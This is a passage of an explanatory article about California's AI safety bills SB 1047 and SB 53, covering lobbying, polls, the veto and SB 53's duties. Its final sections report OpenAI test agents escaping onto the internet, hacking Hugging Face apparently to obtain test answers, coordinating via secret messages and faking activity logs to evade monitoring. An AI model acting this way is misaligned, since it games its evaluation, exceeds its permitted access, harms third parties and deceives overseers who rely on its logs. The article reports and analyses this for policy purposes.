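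Supporters would say that this was the bill's purpose, and that a model with such abilities shouldn't be on the internet for anyone to download. That argument is good if tests can reliably identify these models. The critics' better point was about uncertainty. A company would have had to decide on its own what counted as an unreasonable risk, could not have reversed a release, and might have found out years later that a court disagreed. No open model at the time would have been affected, since the largest models of any kind had reached only about a tenth of the threshold, but Meta and other companies that published their weights were thinking about the models they would train next.

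## How did Wiener answer the opponents of SB 1047, and what did the fight cost him?

Wiener answered his critics in open letters and interviews, and amended the bill for many of those who asked for specific changes. But no amendment could satisfy people who thought AI safety was a job for Congress, that the dangers were unproven, or that developers shouldn't answer for what criminals do with their models. He won over the legislature and, by most polls, the public, but not the governor, and he lost some of his own supporters in the technology industry.

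### Who was on each side

Investors ran the loudest campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, Transformer reported. Y Combinator, which is in Wiener's district and led by Garry Tan, published a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, according to *Little tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico article reposted by Geek News Central. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms, asked Newsom for a veto on September 12 (NVCA, 2024). Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, also "apparently lobbied" against the bill, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten.

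OpenAI opposed the bill, and Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The most influential opponent among researchers was Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited her criticism as an example of disagreement from outside the industry. But according to an article that Alexander quotes, she had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and neither her op-ed nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this.

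Opposition from fellow Democrats was more unusual. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. A week later, she and seven other California members of the House, including Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, wrote to Newsom against the bill. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it too.

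The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, Elon Musk, Hollywood's actors' union and the California branch of the service employees' union. Some AI company employees also supported it, contradicting their own employers. On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom in favor of the bill, according to Wikipedia's article on it.

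In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The letter did not ask him to sign or veto the bill. Anthropic still disliked the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred, the state's binding rules for auditors, the identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Alexander's summary that the company "ultimately came out in support" therefore goes a little too far. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought the bill's backers were partly to blame for the opposition because they had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens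 until very late.

### "National security matters should be regulated at the federal level"

OpenAI (2024) used those words as a heading in its letter to Wiener, written the same day as Anthropic's. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear threats because they have the expertise to manage a crisis and its international consequences. He argued that few people understand these risks, and that states with their own offices would compete with the federal government to hire them. Kwon added that the right balance between open and closed models depends partly on export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

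Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another House Democrat from California, made a similar case to the speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, so they could not easily be dismissed as people who always side with Washington. But they wrote that AI would need international agreements, which only the federal government can negotiate. They also argued that if California stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous open model, somebody in another state could publish one, and Californians could download it.

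Wiener gave his usual reply that Congress was not going to act. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He replied to OpenAI in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that its letter did not "criticize a single provision of the bill". His office also cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

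Wiener's answer to OpenAI was nearly right, since Kwon's objection was almost entirely about who would enforce the rules. Anthropic agreed with Wiener about Congress, writing that the federal government might in theory handle these risks best but that it doubted Congress would act in time. None of this answers Lofgren and Eshoo's point about downloads. Wiener's best answer to that was that the bill reached beyond California, since a company able to spend $100 million on a model is unlikely to stop doing business in the state.

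Andreessen Horowitz disputed even this. Its chief legal officer wrote that the bill didn't tie a developer's duties to doing business in California, so courts would presume that it applied only within the state and companies could escape it by moving. He also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between the states. These two arguments are in tension, because a law that doesn't apply to a developer in Texas doesn't burden it much. Because of the veto, no court had to rule on either argument.

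Wiener was more dismissive of the prediction that companies would leave California, which he called a "tired argument". In his July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that as rivals in frontier technology "Miami and Austin are not a thing."

### Unproven risks

In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that nobody yet knew how to measure the danger of AI models. The bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not finished writing. Developers had no standard tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet their liability would depend on the answer. She also wrote that discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes were already hurting people. She and Eshoo later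 added that the government should address fears of AI-designed weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them.

Wiener answered four days later that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons as a potential threat from their models, and he quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models soon to be able to create pathogens against which "today we cannot defend". He argued that NIST had at least published a detailed draft, and that waiting until the standards were completely clear would mean never legislating. On present harms, he replied that the legislature takes up bills one at a time. He listed nine by his colleagues, on subjects from election deepfakes to automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting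 those as well.

The two disagreed about less than the letters suggest. In July, Wiener had defended the compute threshold partly because it left out models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wanted to legislate on a forecast and was not claiming that the danger had already arrived. Anthropic gave him a fairly specific forecast, that serious misuse would become possible in perhaps one to three years, but its business depends on people believing that its models are powerful.

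Lofgren's point about testing was harder to answer. Wiener cited commitments that AI companies had made to the White House and in Seoul, but these show that the companies had promised to test their models, not that the tests work. An amendment he announced four days after writing to her helped him more. The amended bill required only "reasonable care", so a developer could defend itself by showing that it had used the best tests available, even if those were poor.

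### Other people's crimes

Ball complained that the bill held developers liable for "major crimes committed using their models by third parties". Andreessen Horowitz, which made the fullest case for this view, argued that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that the state should penalize them instead of the people who built a general-purpose tool. The firm said governments have usually regulated technology when a company offers it to consumers, leaving engineers free to research and publish before then. It credited that freedom for much of America's success in technology.

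Wiener replied, as he did to other complaints about liability, that people could already sue developers for negligence. He told Piper that engine makers can be sued over a car accident if a badly designed engine contributed to it. He said he had made this argument to founders, investors and large companies and "never heard a rebuttal". He also noticed that some critics called a catastrophe science fiction and then said they couldn't possibly be liable for one.

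Andreessen Horowitz replied a few weeks later that most users accept a contract with the developer, and that contracts tend to rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. The firm also pointed out, correctly, that the bill added audits, written protocols and fines that ordinary negligence law does not contain. The argument about contracts matters less for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, because people killed by an engineered virus never agreed to the developer's terms, and their loss isn't purely financial.

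Wiener's engine comparison has a weakness. An engine maker is liable for a defective engine, but a model that answers a terrorist's questions may be working as its developer intended. Alexander had a better argument for the same conclusion. He argued that if a terrorist group adapts a company's model, the state can regulate either the company or the terrorists, and the terrorists are unlikely to comply.

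Both sides described the bill inaccurately at times. Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic, since perjury requires a knowing lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also found that opponents had misdescribed the perjury clause, the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered. But Wiener wrote in the same July letter that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. That was not true of the bill at the time, and he did not limit the fines that could be imposed before any harm occurred until he amended the bill in August.

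### What the polls measured

In October 2025 Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the polling, including a poll run jointly by supporters and opponents, showed support "pushing 80%" across the state. Alexander reports the joint poll's result as 62 percent to 25.

Alexander's number for that poll is correct. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, wrote the questions with Ball, who opposed the bill. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the main question described the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's powers. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

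Wiener's higher figure almost certainly comes from other polls. David Binder Research (2024) surveyed Californians in May and found 77 percent in favor, a number Piper had quoted to him in their interview. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported even higher support, but YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) sampled the whole country, and the group that paid for it was a sponsor of the bill. "Pushing 80%" fairly describes the Binder result in California, but Wiener was wrong to suggest that the joint poll had found the same.

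The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported an earlier AIPI survey. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported a poll by his firm, Bold Decision, without naming the client.

| Poll (2024) | Sample | Who was behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Publicized by Economic Security Project Action | 77% for |
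| AIPI, July | California voters | AIPI | 59% for, 20% against |
| Bold Decision, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Client not named | 28% for, 46% against |
| YouGov, September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Economic Security Project Action | 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | A supporter and an opponent | 62% for, 25% against |

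The wording explains much of the spread. YouGov told people that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if testing showed that a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Bold Decision first told its respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. It then said the bill would make "small startup companies", which the bill did not cover, pay up to tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and might drive companies out of the state. It did not mention safety testing or catastrophes. A headline at the time, *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024), called the survey a push poll, a survey designed to shift opinion instead of measuring it.

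Support was also softer than 62 percent suggests. When respondents to the joint poll were told which prominent people were on each side and given the argument that the bill would stifle innovation, the margin narrowed to 48 percent in favor and 33 percent against. The joint poll and Bold Decision's poll used different questions to measure whether people wanted California to act at all. Respondents to the joint poll were asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, which was Wiener's whole premise. In that case, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent wanted to leave AI to Washington. In Bold Decision's poll, which didn't include that condition, 51 percent preferred federal policy and 25 percent state policy.

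Wiener was right that technology workers liked the bill more than other people. In July, 64 percent of them wanted Newsom to sign it, compared with 52 percent of all voters, according to AIPI's *New Poll*. Frazier was skeptical of AI polls in general, comparing them to asking people whether quasars will end the world, when "no one knows, but it sounds scary".

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9. Only one senator had voted no in May. Opposition grew over the summer, even as Wiener mostly made the bill easier on companies.

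Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Of the three objections, he rejected the federal one outright. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He did not discuss liability for other people's crimes. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His position was close to Lofgren's, in that he wanted rules based on evidence of how the abilities of AI systems were developing, which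 he called an "empirical trajectory analysis".

The trade associations had made the same criticism of the threshold in the spring, and it has some merit. But a law that covered small models would have applied to the startups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect, and Alexander wrote that nobody opposed SB 1047 for regulating too few models. Newsom's other test, how a system is used, works well for software that screens job applicants but badly for a model that could help someone design a virus, because it may be too late by the time anyone knows about that use.

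Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted SB 1047 both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the text. He said the largest AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that he would work with the group of experts Newsom was assembling.

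Alexander suspected that Newsom's real reason for the veto was that he owed Conway a political favor. In 2021 Conway had helped organize technology companies against the attempt to recall Newsom, and had given $200,000 himself. This shows that Conway had access to the governor, but not that he changed the decision. Alexander was also relying on anonymous sources who had just lost the fight over the bill. Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had publicly opposed it, which would have given a governor from their party reason enough to hesitate.

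### What it cost him

Piper wrote that Wiener's record had made him one of the technology industry's favorite legislators. In July 2024, Wiener told Fortune, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." A year after the veto, he told Frazier and colleagues that the fight had been "exceptionally painful" even though he knew the public was with him. He also said, "I have supporters who are no longer supporters as a result of it."

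Wiener did not name them, so it is hard to say how many of the more than 100 technology executives who signed the 2018 letter for his transit housing bill turned against him over AI. Conway and Tan both fought SB 1047, but that alone does not show that either had backed him on housing.

The break with Y Combinator is the easiest to trace. In a July 2024 letter, Wiener wrote that it was among the first organizations he had approached for comments in 2023, and that he was still waiting for detailed feedback. By then it had organized founders in his district against him. The letter angrily accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of "highly inflammatory distortions", but it also praised both as respected and talented and invited them to send him amendments.

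Looking back, Wiener thought people had mostly fought over an imagined version of the bill. He said that opponents, and some supporters who read their own hopes into it, had described something far more sweeping than his text. He still seemed bothered by the labs' reaction when he tried to write their own testing promises into law: "now they all hate that".

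## What does SB 53 require, and why is it built differently?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, but lets the developers decide how strict those plans are. SB 1047 would have held them liable for failing to take reasonable care, an approach that Wiener told Frazier and colleagues "didn't fly". He developed SB 53 in stages and based much of it on advice from experts Newsom had chosen.

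### The small bill of January 2025

The first version of SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, which Wiener considered the least controversial parts of SB 1047. He said he would consider adding more once Newsom's experts had reported. Waiting made political sense because Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, and he would have found it hard to make the same objection to provisions his own experts had recommended.

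Newsom had convened those experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, in September 2024. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed his bill and the third was more sympathetic.

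The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. It drew on existing evidence, such as the history of the tobacco industry, research on whistleblower laws, the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and AI companies' own test results. In the final report, the group wrote that there was more evidence than in March that models could help novices with weapons and that developers could lose control of their models.

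The report did not endorse any bill. Its approach became known as "trust but verify", meaning that the state lets companies design their own safety practices but obtains enough information to check them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, quotes its main recommendations:

- Legislators should look at "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.
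- Companies should disclose their internal findings about risk. The group's warning was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, for example if a company ignores its own safety policy.
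- The state should be able to change both the number in any threshold and what the threshold measures. It should be wary of thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models.

The group also emphasized independent evaluation of companies' safety practices.

### The July expansion and the September cuts

On July 9, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as major cyberattacks or the loss of control of a model, to the attorney general within 15 days. About a week earlier, the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating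 AI, which removed the most immediate threat to the bill.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the July version of SB 53 applied to developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, regardless of their revenue, and let the attorney general update that definition from 2027. Before September, the bill also required independent audits starting in 2030.

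Wiener then cut the bill back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes in the text of September 5, which it says were meant to answer opponents' concerns:

- The audits disappeared.
- The revenue line for the heavier duties, by then $100 million, rose to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to redefine who was covered. The Department of Technology could only recommend changes to the legislature.
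- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they had caused actual harm.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

Incident reports now went to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that choosing an agency was one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because the obvious candidates say they don't want the job.

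The final bill adopted the ideas of Newsom's expert group on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. But it dropped the audits, which the committee said had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and it used company revenue as a threshold, which the group had advised against.

The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener expanded it. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

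### Who has to do what

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers. The lower tier covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and the upper tier covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't escape the upper tier by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. But an independent lab that has raised billions from investors and sold very little would be in the lower tier.

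Every frontier developer has four main duties:

1. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company.
2. It must report critical safety incidents.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.
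4. It must not silence or punish the employees whom the whistleblower provisions cover.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must address ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

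When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The committee thought this especially important because the most serious dangers may appear well before a model's release. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years.

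SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener had already spent years overriding cities on housing. The law is more accommodating toward federal rules. If the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter, a developer can follow that rule instead of California's.

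The CalCompute provisions only create a 14-member group to write a plan for a computing cluster by January 1, 2027, and even that takes effect only if the legislature provides money. Rozenshtein asked Wiener whether California could afford a useful cluster when training runs might soon cost billions of dollars. Wiener conceded that the state still had to work out the funding, but said the program was at least a first step and that more than one University of California campus wanted to host it.

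### What counts as an incident

The duty to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
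- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

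Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

### Whistleblowers

Wiener thought the whistleblower section was significant because California law otherwise mainly protects employees who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities, even legal ones, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without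 the report. If the company loses, a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send monthly updates to each person who files one, and share the complaints with directors and officers every quarter.

But these rights belong only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objected that this excludes thousands of other staff, along with freelancers and outside partners, and reported that Wiener made or accepted the restriction while negotiating with industry in the final weeks. The criticism is largely right, because the people who notice a problem first may not work in safety. An engineer outside the safety team can still use the older law to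 report a violation of SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Whether a company can declare that it has no policy

In October 2025, Rozenshtein asked Wiener about an apparent loophole. He and Frazier had read the law as allowing a developer simply to announce that it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed, but said a company that had decided to "blow it off" would have to admit it, and he expected the embarrassment to deter nearly everyone.

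SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, defined as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A page stating that the company has no such protocols would not meet that definition, and the attorney general could seek a fine for failing to publish a compliant document.

Wiener's description is more accurate about what goes into the framework. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could probably write that it seldom uses outside assessors. It could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous. It could also weaken a framework that had become inconvenient, as long as it published the change and a reason.

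He also said, wrongly, that developers making less than $500 million would have to disclose a summary of their safety policy. The statute doesn't require them to have one, and the report they publish with a new model need not mention catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* made the opposite mistake, saying that only companies making $500 million or more had to comply.

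SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" the promises they publish, which makes those promises legal duties, though a company can still choose to promise very little. Wiener had wanted roughly this since the labs first made voluntary promises in 2023, and he undersold the law by calling it mainly a transparency measure.

### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
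|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or costly fine-tuning of a covered model | More than 10^26 operations at any cost; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties | Write and follow a safety protocol, test the model, take reasonable care, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers publish and follow their own framework and summarize their risk assessments; all frontier developers report incidents |
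| Audits | Outside audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | No requirement |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages for harm caused by a violation | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; fines of up to 10% of the cost of computation (30% for later violations), only after harm or an imminent threat | Attorney general; fines of up to $1 million per violation, large developers only, whether or not there is harm |

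SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on nearly every point, but its fines are easier to trigger. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine even if no one has been hurt.

### One incident at two companies

Suppose a company loses control of a frontier model during internal testing, and the model reaches a hospital's computers and changes the settings on several infusion pumps, injuring three patients. The company had $2 billion in revenue last year.

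This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the pumps are still running on the wrong settings, it must warn the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can also check whether the company followed its framework. Reporting on day 40 and skipping a containment step promised in the framework would be two violations, with a maximum combined fine of $2 million, which is 0.1% of the company's revenue.

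A developer with $200 million in revenue and no larger affiliates would have the same deadlines. But the civil penalties cover only large frontier developers, so the smaller company would face no fine under SB 53 if it reported on day 40 or never. It would not have had to write a framework, so it couldn't have broken one. Its safety staff would have the same protection against retaliation, but the company would not have to offer them an anonymous reporting channel. The injured patients could sue either company for negligence, as they could have before SB 53.

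SB 1047 would have treated the two companies alike if each had spent more than $100 million on computation for the model, which the smaller one could have done with investors' money. If the computation had cost $150 million and a violation had caused the injuries, the attorney general could have sought damages and a fine of up to $15 million from either company.

Now suppose the model injures no one but steals confidential files and does $40 million of damage, far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. Neither company would have to report this unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way described in the fourth part of the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI had an incident much like this in July 2026.

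### Which companies took sides

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters in September 2025. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, it said that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year and would formalize what it and other leading labs already did. It feared that without a law, labs would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, but a competitor that planned to stop publishing such documents would have to reconsider.

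Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which critics had accused of writing SB 1047.

OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the lists of SB 53's supporters and opponents. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed the law, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, so Engadget probably confused it with SB 1047.

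The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. In their joint letter, these three groups quoted the working group's warning about company size and argued that a law about dangerous models should not depend on the developer's revenue. The working group's report supported their argument. SB 53 partly meets the objection by requiring smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but it doesn't penalize those that fail to do so.

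The three associations also wanted the bill to give developers 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, allow more flexibility when a company could not establish the facts within 15 days, and state clearly that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

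### Whether disclosure is enough

Other critics thought the law was too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law had lost safety and liability provisions in concessions after lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly committee, which otherwise presents the bill sympathetically, called it "very light-touch" and its enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. The committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed. The version it passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

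The basic complaint about SB 53 is that a company can comply by accurately describing inadequate precautions. No official has to approve the company's framework, and unless that framework forbids it, the company can release a model it considers dangerous without violating the statute.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, gives the fullest reply. Regulators face an "evidence dilemma" in which setting detailed rules now may lock in the wrong ones, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later, while companies, which have most of the expertise, work out good practice. Cuéllar, one of the report's many authors, co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is partly a defense of the law by one of the people whose advice shaped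 it.

The reply is reasonable for 2025, when few people could have said exactly which safeguards a statute should require. But it holds only if the evidence reaches the state, and the law's first serious test went badly on that point.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and some 700 joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local.

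On August 10 the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI had let in.

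Snow's answer is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody has reported a death, an injury, or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to rule out. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, which is narrower than Mission Local's description of the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", and this evaluation was testing hacking skills. The state would still have had to find that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials may have concluded that it didn't, though the text also allows the opposite conclusion.

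Even without a duty to report, OpenAI had other obligations under SB 53. It had to follow its own framework, including any provisions on models circumventing oversight during internal use. It had to give the state a summary of any risk assessment it made of that use. It also could not mislead the public about how it was managing catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. If he found that OpenAI had not followed its framework, he could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

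Wiener blamed the veto, telling Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack through "multiple state pathways", but he did not list them. The most plausible one is the annual audit, in which an auditor would have had to check whether OpenAI was following its safety protocol. OpenAI gave the outside investigators only 18 days of activity to examine, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Fining OpenAI under SB 1047 would have been harder, because the state would have had to link a violation to actual harm or an imminent threat.

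The veto was only one reason the attack went unreported. Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 gave major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of incidents companies would have to report. In September he accepted amendments that limited some categories to cases of actual harm, so that a developer's loss of control of a model counted only if it caused death or injury. The Hugging Face attack might well have been reportable under the July version.

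Newsom's spokesperson answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident, so fixing the gap would take a new bill.

In August OpenAI asked for a stricter law. Engadget reported that the company called SB 53 an "important foundation" and proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. The first proposal closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI may have wanted to influence how the law was tightened because it could no longer prevent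 the change, but the proposal would still close part of the gap.

Whether companies are following the rest of SB 53 is less clear. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders can't see the quarterly summaries or the incident reports, because the law keeps them confidential. Three months later, Ziosi's list of California's unfinished tasks included deciding how detailed the frameworks should be, sorting the incident reports, and making sure that the state hears enough about serious incidents.

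## Did his views change, or only his bills?

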